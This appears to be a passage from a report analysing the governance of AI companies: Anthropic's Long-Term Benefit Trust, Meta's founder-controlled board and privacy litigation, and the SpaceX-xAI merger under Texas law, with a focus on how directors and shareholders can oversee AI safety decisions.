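The oldest criticism is that the trust may have no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since the post, which predates the offering, the trust has gained the right to elect a majority of directors, and Anthropic has filed the trust agreement. The objection that the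 trust's power is undemonstrated is harder to answer, because the public has yet to see the trustees win a serious disagreement with management. They may have settled disagreements in private, or there may have been none.

According to Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who criticise "mission guardians" at AI companies, consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of its investors could end the trust. They were writing before the offering. If ending the trust now requires the support of the founders and employees, outside investors have lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued.

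A more practical complaint is that the trust has been slow to use its powers. In a year when Anthropic was preparing for the largest share offering on record, the trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months and so temporarily gave up its majority on the board. A body whose main power is to fill four seats ought to have candidates ready, even though finding a director for such a company takes time and an unsuitable one could do more harm than a vacancy.

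Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support this view. They have run a health charity, a think tank and a central bank, and Stubbs is an astrophysicist who advises the government on national security. Any of them could recognise an evasive answer, but none made a career in AI safety research, and they would probably need help to tell whether a test had understated a model's abilities. OpenAI's Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026 partly to fill a similar gap, and Anthropic's trust could do the same with its vacant place.

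The trustees also rely on the company they are supposed to check. Anthropic chose their predecessors, supplies most of their information and can refuse some of their requests. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Members of the public cannot, although the trust exists for their benefit. The company's power to sue is less worrying while the trust controls the board, because the directors it elected could stop the company from suing the trustees. The dependence on Anthropic for information is more serious, because trustees who do not know about a problem have no reason to use their powers.

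### Who can sue over the mission

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporate statute, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty of a PBC's directors to balance profit against its mission. They must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are also enough.

The offering therefore made it far easier to bring such a lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected in October, 2% of Anthropic would have been worth about $30 billion. After the listing, a stockholder needed only about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A pension fund or a group of employees could easily own that many.

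The trust probably could not sue, because its single share has no economic value and is far less than 2% of the total. If criminals used one of Anthropic's models to attack a hospital, the patients could not sue under this section either unless they owned enough stock. Under the statute, the company's public purpose does not give directors a duty to those patients. OpenAI's restructuring had to satisfy two attorneys general because a charity controlled the company. No charity controls Anthropic, so no public official has the same role there.

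A stockholder who met the threshold would still find the case hard to win. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not make one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any serious decision about releasing an AI model would pass the last part of that test. The same deference protects directors who delay a release if investors who wanted the revenue sue them. Unless a company's charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest are not disloyal just because they get the balance wrong, so the usual charter clause protects them from paying damages. A court order to reconsider the decision would be a more realistic outcome than damages.

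A plaintiff's best argument would rest on the requirement that directors be informed. If Anthropic's board approved a release without seeing a test that the model had failed, a stockholder could argue that the directors had never balanced the risks. The directors would reply that they had relied in good faith on what the executives told them, which Delaware law allows. The stockholder would then need evidence that the directors had reason to doubt the executives' account, and most of that evidence would be inside the company.

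## Meta: a founder whom the board cannot outvote

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder, chief executive and chairman of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models. He alone has enough votes to elect every director, whereas Anthropic's seven founders share one block of votes and cannot use it to choose most of the board. Meta's other directors can learn a good deal about the company, but Zuckerberg can replace them if they use what they learn against him.

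### Half the votes with one eleventh of the shares

Meta has two classes of common stock. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares on 1 April 2026. Together with a small number of Class A shares, these made up about 13.5% of Meta's stock and gave him 60.8% of the votes.

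He could keep control with much less. Let x be the fraction of a company's stock that consists of ten-vote shares, all of them in the founder's hands. Everyone else holds the remaining 1 − x, at one vote a share. The founder has exactly half the votes when

10x = 1 − x

which gives x = 1/11, or about 9.1%. With any more than that, he wins every vote that needs a simple majority.

Based on the April figures, Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his shares before his voting power fell to 50%, assuming each share he sold became a one-vote share. If he sold none, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, an increase of more than half, to reduce his voting power to 50%.

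A founder who wants to give away most of his wealth will eventually have to give up voting control if all his stock carries votes. In 2016 the board of Facebook, as Meta was then called, approved a plan to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could part with most of his stock and stay in control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan just before the trial. Another shareholder later sued to make Zuckerberg and the directors repay the $21.8 million that Facebook had spent on the plan and the $68.7 million it had paid for the first plaintiffs' legal fees. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed that suit because the shareholder had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would be futile.

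Other shareholders would not immediately gain control of Meta's board if the Class B shares fell below half the votes. Directors would then move from one-year terms to staggered three-year terms, and only the board could fill vacancies.

### What a Meta director can do

Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) give directors good access to the company. Directors can speak directly to any manager, and the board and its committees can hire their own advisers at Meta's expense. The independent directors normally meet without management at every regular board meeting. The lead independent director, former deputy Treasury secretary Robert Kimmitt, can call special meetings and add items to the agenda without Zuckerberg's consent. In the survey that Sharpe cites, few lead directors had as much control over the agenda.

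A director who suspected that Zuckerberg was withholding the results of an AI safety test could therefore ask the staff who ran it, demand the records, or persuade a majority of the board to order their release. That majority could also dismiss him as chief executive.

He would still have 60.8% of the votes, enough to elect a new board that could reappoint him. The directors he replaced would lose their right to see the records.

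The directors also could not easily appeal to the public. The guidelines forbid them to speak to the media about Meta without approval from its communications team, and require them to keep board discussions confidential. A director could resign in protest, but she would probably still have to keep the details to herself.

Meta's directors can therefore persuade Zuckerberg but cannot overrule him for long. They have some leverage, because replacing a board that had asked about a dangerous model would alarm employees, investors and regulators, and he might prefer to hand over the test results. But he has survived several scandals, and the directors would be relying on his wish to avoid another.

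### The privacy order that Facebook had to follow

The best-documented failure of oversight at Meta concerns users' data. In 2011 Facebook settled a privacy case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. The FTC's final order, issued in July 2012, required the company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to get an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. The board's audit committee was responsible for monitoring compliance.

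*In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation* (Slights, 2019), a Court of Chancery opinion, recounts what happened next. Facebook let outside apps collect data about their users and those users' friends. A personality quiz that a Cambridge University researcher put on the site in 2014 attracted about 270,000 users but gathered data on at least 50 million people. The researcher's company sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. When The Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook obtained written assurances that everyone involved had deleted the data, but did not tell its users. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data and used it in the 2016 American presidential campaign.

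The FTC then investigated whether Facebook had broken the 2012 order. In June 2019 Facebook's board approved a settlement in which the company paid $5 billion and accepted new restrictions for 20 years.

### How shareholders obtained the records

Shareholders of a Delaware company can inspect some of its records if they have a proper purpose. To investigate wrongdoing, a shareholder must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, a standard Slights called the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. The shareholder needs only some evidence and does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

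A construction workers' union fund demanded Facebook's records in April 2018, and the company gave it about 1,700 heavily redacted pages. When the fund sued for more, Facebook replied that outsiders had defeated an adequate privacy system. This claim had some support, because an independent firm had approved Facebook's controls in three successive assessments. The fund relied mainly on news reports, including one about a former manager who said senior executives had ignored his warnings.

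Slights ruled for the fund in May 2019. News reports are hearsay, but he could consider them if they were reliable enough. The 2012 order helped the fund most, because it gave Facebook a specific legal obligation of a kind missing in the SolarWinds case. Slights emphasised that he had found no wrongdoing by Facebook's leaders.

Facebook eventually produced 4,675 records totaling 33,888 pages, according to Meta's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). Another shareholder had filed a derivative suit in April 2018, within weeks of the scandal. The union fund and two others persuaded the court to pause that suit until they had the records, which could supply the specific facts a derivative suit needs.

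The shareholders' combined complaint was ready in November 2021. In May 2023 Laster refused to dismiss its main claims. He had to take the allegations as true at that stage, and he called them "encyclopedic and specific". SecurityWeek reported that he doubted most of the relevant directors would be willing to confront Zuckerberg, because many had close personal and business ties to him.

Slights refused two other demands in 2019 from shareholders who wanted to investigate executive pay at Facebook, because the shareholders had no credible basis for suspecting disloyalty (Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court Denies Section 220 Demand* (2019)). But in February 2021, in a case about the FTC settlement, he ordered the company to give a Rhode Island pension fund electronic messages from board members (A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Partially Grants Section 220 Demand* (2021)). Such messages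 can show what directors knew even if the minutes omit it.

### A trial that lasted one day

The shareholders' two main accusations were that Facebook's directors and senior officers had allowed repeated violations of users' privacy, and that the board had agreed to the $5 billion payment to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). If the second accusation was true, Zuckerberg got all the benefit of the protection while other shareholders bore most of its cost. At his current stake, he would lose about 13.5 cents of every dollar the company overpaid.

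The trial opened on 16 July 2025. It was the first trial of an oversight claim since the Caremark decision in 1996, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). By then the shareholders had collected 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg, and four attempts at mediation had failed. The two sides settled on the second morning, before Zuckerberg had to testify in court, and a judge had approved the terms by early April 2026.

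The directors' insurers agreed to pay $190 million, less than 3% of the $7 billion. The money goes to Meta after the plaintiffs' lawyers take their fees.

Meta also agreed to the rule changes listed in its *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025). Until then, Zuckerberg had helped decide whether a director's outside business created a conflict of interest, which gave him a say in whether the people supervising him were suitable. The lead independent director now makes that assessment, and a committee of independent directors resolves disagreements. Meta must also send a board committee quarterly summaries of the privacy concerns that employees report through its whistleblower hotline. This gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive, though company staff presumably write the summaries. The summaries would not have to include an engineer's warning about a dangerous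 AI model unless it involved privacy.

Because the case settled, no judge decided whether anyone had neglected the 2012 order or overpaid the FTC for Zuckerberg's sake. The defendants denied all wrongdoing, and under its terms the settlement is not an admission. The payment reflects what the insurers were willing to spend to avoid the cost and risk of a verdict, so it neither proves the accusations nor clears the directors. The rulings by Slights and Laster remain useful to other shareholders, but neither judge had to decide how much oversight would have been enough. The settlement prevents Meta and its shareholders from bringing the same claims again on the company's behalf.

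### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025, four months before the trial. Many people saw it as an attempt to win back companies that were considering moving to other states after recent court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

One part of the law narrows shareholders' inspection rights. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and they can usually get only formal documents, such as board minutes, the papers directors received for a meeting, recent financial statements, and the questionnaires directors complete about their independence. If a company has no minutes, a court can order substitutes. It can also order other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling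 need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential.

Shareholders will therefore find it much harder to obtain directors' messages like those Slights ordered Facebook to produce in 2021. If executives never put a warning in the board papers, a shareholder may see only that the directors were uninformed. That could support a claim against the directors, as omissions from Boeing's records did, but it would reveal little about what the executives knew. The new limits apply to shareholders, so a director's own right to records becomes more valuable by comparison.

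The other part of SB 21 creates "safe harbours", which are steps that protect the people involved in a deal from legal challenge when a controlling shareholder has a personal interest in it. Most such deals now qualify if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested shareholders approves them. Companies previously needed both approvals to be sure of the courts' usual deference, and they still need both for a deal in which the controller takes the company private. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that a court cannot undo a qualifying deal or award damages over it.

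If Zuckerberg wanted Meta to buy a business he owned, a committee of directors he had elected could approve the purchase, and the other shareholders would not need to vote. But the committee would have to know the material facts. A founder who concealed something important, as John Haley allegedly did with his pay proposal, should lose the protection of the law's safe harbours. The law has made honest disclosure to the committee more important, because the committee's approval may be the only check on the deal. The safe harbours do not cover a board that ignores a safety problem.

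Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the safe harbours under Delaware's constitution. He argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and had wiped out existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in Rutledge v. Clearway on 27 February 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), the ruling covered the safe harbours and their application to past deals, but not the new inspection rules.

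### Is founder control good for a company?

Meta's board says that the ten-vote shares let it and management concentrate on the long term. The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani took this argument further in 2016, writing that a founder may see value in a project that he cannot prove to anyone else. Investors who could remove him might stop the project too early, so he asks to keep control when he takes their money.

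Zuckerberg's record gives this argument some support. According to Meta, $100 invested in the company at the end of 2020 had shrunk to $44 by the end of 2022. Ordinary shareholders might well have forced a chief executive out by then. Zuckerberg stayed, and the same investment was worth $243 at the end of 2025. But $100 invested in the companies Meta compares itself with would have grown to $445 over the same five years.

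Critics worry about entrenchment, meaning that a founder can stay in charge after he stops being the best person for the job. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, a Meta shareholder, proposed in 2026 that the company phase out the extra votes, ideally within seven years. It blamed Zuckerberg's control for privacy fines and other governance failures, and for a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, after investors were alarmed by its AI spending. A fall in the share price is weak evidence of bad management, since a long-term project may look wasteful for years. The fines are better evidence, because they can't be explained by investors misjudging a long-term project.

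Studies of American companies suggest that the benefits of founder control fade. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in 2010 that companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste later found that companies with two classes of stock were worth more than similar companies when they went public, but lost this advantage over the following years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies with permanent supervoting stock to those with a "sunset clause", which ends the extra votes after a set time or event. Seven or more years after going public, the companies without a sunset clause traded at a significant discount to those with one.

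These findings are correlations, and founders who agree to a sunset clause may differ from those who refuse. But the findings are consistent with founders' incentives. As a founder sells shares, he bears less of the loss from his mistakes, while his votes still protect him. Meta went public in 2012 and is well past the age at which the studies find a benefit.

None of this research measures harm to people outside the company. A founder who does not fear his shareholders can either delay a dangerous AI model at great expense or release it over his directors' objections.

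### The board and Meta's AI programme

In June 2025, Meta's board dissolved its privacy and product compliance committee and divided the work between two new committees. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) had given the old committee principal responsibility for overseeing compliance in AI development.

The audit and privacy committee now oversees "product compliance", which includes generative AI. It also oversees the accounts, the auditors, tax, cybersecurity, young users' wellbeing and the privacy programme that the FTC requires. It met five times in the second half of 2025. The risk and strategy committee advises on balancing growth against risk, and met twice. Its members are Charles Songhurst, a technology investor; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; John Arnold, a former energy trader; and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

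Meta's board is better prepared than Boeing's was, because one of its committees' listed duties include generative AI. But "compliance" means following laws and company policies, and a model could satisfy both and still help someone build a weapon. The proxy statement's description of the committees doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities or a power to stop releases like the one OpenAI's safety committee has. Kimmitt's letter to shareholders describes "active oversight" of Meta's AI strategy, but its examples are investments in talent and technology, development of advanced models, and expansion of infrastructure. Meta may privately give its directors detailed safety reports, but if so, it has told shareholders little about them.

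The board considers every director except Zuckerberg independent, and the company does not use the stock-exchange exemption that Anthropic has used. But some directors have ties to Zuckerberg or to Meta's spending on AI. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that evaluates his performance, was finance chief of his philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, in which Andreessen's firm had a stake. Dina Powell McCormick left the board that December and became Meta's president, helping to run its computing infrastructure. A director who hopes to do business with Meta or work there has a reason to avoid a fight with its founder, though these ties do not show that anyone is disloyal.

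Other shareholders can ask for more information but cannot force Meta to provide it. At the annual meeting in May 2026, they voted on proposals for reports on how Meta uses data to develop AI and on the privacy risks of its chatbots. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that the board opposed both proposals and both failed. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that the chatbot proposal received 21.3% of the vote. Based on the share counts Meta filed after the meeting, Class A shares carried only about 34% of the votes present. If all the Class B votes went against the proposal, roughly three-fifths of the Class A votes supported it. The board also opposed a proposal that would have required Meta to publish the results for each class separately, which would have made such estimates unnecessary.

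## SpaceX and xAI: one founder across several companies, under Texas law

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk, whereas Meta's can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, although he has the votes to replace them afterwards. SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, and it became an AI developer in February 2026 by buying xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Musk was chief executive of both companies. He also runs Tesla, which had invested in xAI and develops AI for cars and robots. When he tells one company's board about a deal with another of his companies, the directors cannot assume that he is putting their company's interests first.

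### xAI's changes of form

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. By May 2024, xAI had given up this status without announcing it. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission. Musk controlled xAI with or without the status, but giving it up ended the duty to publish a yearly report, which might have told outsiders something about Grok's effects.

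In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, with stock. TaxProf Blog (2026) puts X's value in the deal at $33 billion. In July SpaceX committed $2 billion to xAI, but xAI needed much more. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also scrutinising xAI more closely because Grok had spread sexualised images.

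SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. The companies used a two-step merger that let them avoid repaying billions of dollars of debt and shielded SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). This structure may protect SpaceX's assets if someone wins a lawsuit over Grok, but SpaceX's directors still have to oversee xAI.

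### Who decided what xAI was worth

SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares, so the price depended on the companies' relative values. Morgan Stanley, long Musk's preferred bank, advised both sides, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima (2026) republished. Merging companies usually hire separate advisers so that each has someone representing its interests. The bank estimated that SpaceX could be worth as much as $1.26 trillion and xAI as much as $294 billion. The two boards valued the companies at $1 trillion and $250 billion as of 30 January, and the companies signed the merger agreement the next day.

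Under those figures, xAI's investors received 20% of the combined company. If SpaceX's board had insisted on the bank's highest estimate for SpaceX and still valued xAI at $250 billion, those investors would have received about 17%. If the board had used the $800 billion at which SpaceX had recently planned a sale of existing shares, they would have received about 24%. At the combined value of $1.25 trillion, each percentage point was worth $12.5 billion. The bank's highest estimates for both companies would have given xAI's investors 19%, close to the agreed share. But Morgan Stanley did not provide a fairness opinion, which is a bank's formal statement that a price is fair to its client. The Journal noted that these opinions are less common when both companies are private.

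Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* reports that the companies had separate law firms, with Gibson Dunn representing SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell representing xAI. The partners leading xAI's team had also advised on its merger with X, and one of them had been a lead lawyer on Musk's purchase of Twitter.

The public does not know what SpaceX's directors learned about xAI before they agreed to the price. They may have commissioned their own study of its debts and legal risks, or relied on forecasts from Musk's executives. In an ordinary merger, the buyer's chief executive looks for weaknesses that the seller would prefer to hide. Musk already knew xAI's weaknesses, but he was also one of its sellers. Because he owned part of both companies, a high price for xAI would have benefited him directly only if he owned a larger share of xAI than of SpaceX.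 He might still have wanted the deal even if SpaceX overpaid, because xAI needed the money.

Published accounts also do not establish whether SpaceX formed a committee of directors with no interest in xAI. At least one director, Antonio Gracias, had a large interest. He runs Valor, an investment firm whose leaders had become more involved in managing xAI. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor under three contracts that require about $20.2 billion in total payments. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees those payments.

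The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, argues that Musk avoided many of the usual checks by merging the companies while both were private. A merger between two listed companies under his control would normally have involved a special committee, outside advisers, a fairness opinion and a shareholder vote, and public investors would probably have sued. The deal also used new entities in Nevada, where a controlling shareholder has narrower legal duties than in Delaware. The post predicted closer scrutiny when SpaceX sold shares to the public, after the merger was complete.

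### Tesla's money and Tesla's chips

In January 2024 Musk, who already had xAI, wrote on X that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. That June, a pension fund and other Tesla shareholders sued him in Delaware, alleging that he had started a competitor to Tesla, hired away Tesla's AI staff, and diverted scarce Nvidia chips from Tesla to X and xAI. They also accused Tesla's directors of letting him do it. Musk said that Tesla had nowhere to run the chips and that they would have sat in a warehouse.

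If that was true, moving the chips may have done Tesla little harm. But a chief executive whose two companies want the same chips should not decide alone which one needs them more. Tesla's directors would have needed to know about the transfer beforehand and to hear from an engineer whether Tesla's data centre was ready.

In January 2026, Tesla revealed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI, the company that Tesla shareholders had accused of taking Tesla's resources. The news surprised shareholders, according to Fortune (2026), although Tesla had held a non-binding vote on such an investment in November 2025. More shares voted for it than against, but many abstained. After the merger, Tesla converted its investment into SpaceX shares. At the expected offering price of $135, its 19 million shares were worth about $2.6 billion. Tesla had a profit on paper, but that does not settle the claim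 that xAI's business should have belonged to Tesla from the start.

SpaceX's charter makes a similar claim against Musk much harder. It lets him own and run companies that compete with SpaceX, and releases him from the duty to offer SpaceX many of the business opportunities that come to him. SpaceX and Tesla are working together on two projects, Macrohard and Terafab, but by June 2026 they had not settled the financial terms or how to handle intellectual property.

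### A chief executive only he can remove

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026), filed on 3 June, sets out the terms of control. As at Meta, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX estimated in the prospectus that Musk would have 82.3% of the votes if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more. SpaceX (2026) later announced that the banks had done so.

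Class B holders alone elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which means five of the eight directors. Musk holds 91.6% of the Class B shares. All shareholders vote together on the other three seats, but he has a majority of those votes too. He can remove any director without giving a reason or calling a meeting, by signing a document.

The charter also makes Musk chief executive and chairman, and only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him from either position. SpaceX's directors would therefore need his consent to dismiss him, even if he had misled them. They could still vote to reject a merger or delay a new version of Grok, but he could then replace them and reverse the decision.

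Musk could sell most of his stock and keep this power. Class B holders elect a majority of the board as long as any Class B shares exist, and people other than Musk hold only about 477 million of those shares. If they kept them all, he could outvote them with slightly more than that, less than 4% of SpaceX's total stock. At Meta, Zuckerberg would lose his majority long before his stake fell that low. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected that SpaceX's supervoting shares have no expiry date.

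### The directors' ties to Musk

SpaceX's board classifies five of its eight directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Sriram's Reuters summary of the directors' backgrounds describes several links to Musk or to the value of his companies. Luke Nosek co-founded PayPal with Musk and runs a fund that invests heavily in SpaceX-related businesses. Steve Jurvetson is a former Tesla director. Ira Ehrenpreis is still on Tesla's board, so he could be on both sides of a deal between Tesla and SpaceX. Donald Harrison works for Google, a SpaceX investor that sells competing AI models. Randy Glein's venture capital firm is also an investor in SpaceX, and he attended its board meetings as an observer for more than 16 years before becoming a director.

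Directors whose firms own SpaceX stock have a good reason to oppose a bad deal, but they may also want to invest in whatever Musk starts next.

SpaceX uses the stock-exchange exemption for controlled companies, as Anthropic does. This allows Gracias, whom the board does not classify as independent, to sit on the compensation and nominating committee with Ehrenpreis and Nosek. Glein and Jurvetson were the only members of the audit committee at the time of the offering, with a third to join within a year. They review deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies, which is a lot of work for two part-time directors. xAI alone bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025.

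### Tornetta v. Musk

A Delaware judge, McCormick, had already examined how Ehrenpreis and Gracias dealt with Musk. In 2018 both were on the Tesla committee that negotiated a pay package for him worth up to $55.8 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. After a trial, McCormick ruled in January 2024 that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the deal, so the defendants had to prove that the package was fair.

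She found no meaningful negotiation. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Gracias had done business with him for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family. Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. They may have sincerely thought the package was good for Tesla, but nobody bargained hard for it on the company's behalf.

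The package had won about 73% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Musk and his brother. An informed vote would have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta, but McCormick held that this vote was not informed. The proxy statement, which Tesla sent shareholders before the vote, wrongly described key directors as independent and left out important details of the negotiations. Shareholders knew how much Musk could earn but not how little the directors had done to limit it. McCormick cancelled the whole package.

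The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that remedy in December 2025, restoring the package and awarding $1 in nominal damages. Musk had already done the work and Tesla had met its targets, so cancelling his options would have left him unpaid for six years of work. The court ruled only on the remedy and did not overturn McCormick's findings about the directors or the proxy statement.

The ruling makes it hard to undo a friendly board's decision after the founder has done what he agreed to do. A court would also find it hard to separate SpaceX from xAI now that investors have exchanged their shares and the public has bought stock in the combined company. Someone who thinks a board is too close to its founder has to sue early, which is difficult if the facts about the directors come out only at trial.

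In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion Class B shares. He can vote them now, but he can keep them only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Together with a second grant that depends partly on building enormous data centres in space, these shares carry about a fifth of all SpaceX votes.

### What Texas law adds

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, soon after McCormick's decision. In 2025, Texas gave directors more protection. State law now presumes that the directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith, on an informed basis, lawfully and in the company's interests. To win, a plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's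 legal powers. The complaint must describe the circumstances in detail (FindLaw, *Texas Business Organizations Code § 21.419*).

These rules make less difference to oversight claims than to conflict-of-interest claims. Delaware already requires shareholders to prove bad faith when they sue directors for ignoring a safety warning. But a founder on both sides of a deal in Delaware may have to prove that it was fair, unless he used one of the safe harbours created by SB 21. In Texas, a shareholder would lose if they could prove only that SpaceX paid too much for xAI, but would have a better case if they could prove that Musk had deliberately hidden xAI's debts from the board.

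Most shareholders could not bring that case on SpaceX's behalf. Delaware allows someone with a single share to file a derivative suit, but Texas lets a listed company require plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of its stock, and SpaceX chose the maximum. At the expected offering price, 3% was worth about $53 billion. It was worth about $75 billion in mid-June, when SpaceX's market value rose above $2.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading* (2026). It was worth about $57 billion in early December, based on the $1.9 trillion valuation in El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026).

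Smaller shareholders can combine their stakes to reach the threshold. Based on the figures in the prospectus, however, only Musk and the funds that Gracias manages appear to clear it alone. Musk and Gracias are also the two people most likely to be accused in a lawsuit over the xAI deal.

A federal court enforced a threshold of this kind in March 2026. It dismissed Vladimir Gusinsky's derivative suit against Southwest Airlines' directors because he owned only 100 of about 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas’s Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) calls the decision a significant validation of the Texas law. Other courts could still disagree, as SpaceX warned its investors.

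Texas also limits what shareholders can find out before they sue. They can inspect company records if they have held shares for at least six months or own at least 5% of the stock, but those records generally exclude emails and text messages. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), a listed company can refuse a request connected with a lawsuit that the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring. The shareholder can still seek documents in the lawsuit itself or ask a judge to order an inspection. These limits would make it much harder for SpaceX's investors to gather facts for a derivative suit through an inspection, as Facebook's investors did.

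SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes, including claims under federal securities law, to the Texas Business Court. Under the June prospectus, arbitration, a private hearing outside court, is the fallback if another court refuses to transfer a dispute there. Fortune (2026) instead reported that arbitration would be compulsory for every shareholder claim. In both court and arbitration, shareholders give up a jury and cannot bring a class action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same claim. An investor who lost a few thousand dollars would have to pay for a whole case alone. Arbitration would also keep more evidence private. Much of what the public knows about the boards of OpenAI, Mindbody and Facebook comes from court records.

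Shareholders will struggle even to ask SpaceX for a report on Grok like the one Meta's investors requested on its chatbots. Anyone who submits a proposal must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has about 82% of the votes, so nobody can meet that requirement without soliciting him.

### Investors who knew the terms

SpaceX's defenders can reply that nobody had to buy the stock. Ross Gerber, an investor in several Musk companies, told the Journal that "if you don't like it, you leave". The prospectus disclosed Musk's votes, the 3% threshold and the limits on lawsuits, and investors still pushed the share price up in the first days of trading. Many investors have also done well from his earlier deals. Banks that financed his purchase of Twitter eventually recovered about the full value of their loans, plus years of high interest.

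This is a good answer to people who bought shares in June 2026 and later complained about Musk's control. It is less convincing for earlier investors, who had bought into a rocket company and ended up owning an AI business. Some of them thought xAI's investors had received too much of the combined company. They could not sell on a stock exchange because SpaceX was still private.

Investors can also know who controls a company without knowing what is happening inside it. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained that the June filing did not disclose the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. A buyer who accepted Musk's control might still have wanted to know about those departures. People who appear in sexualised images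 made by Grok never agreed to SpaceX's terms and, unlike buyers, have no choice about accepting his control.

### What is not public about Grok

SpaceX's public description of board oversight is very general. Directors watch the most significant risks, and managers assess and control them. The audit committee's listed duties cover the accounts and legal compliance, and the other committee's cover pay and nominations. Neither list mentions safety tests of AI models.

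It is not public whether SpaceX's directors see Grok's test results, before or after a release, or who would present them. It is also not public whether the engineers who ran the tests can speak to directors without Musk, whether a model has ever needed the board's approval, or what xAI's directors, and later SpaceX's, learned about the sexualised images and did in response. There may be a careful private process, but outsiders cannot check.

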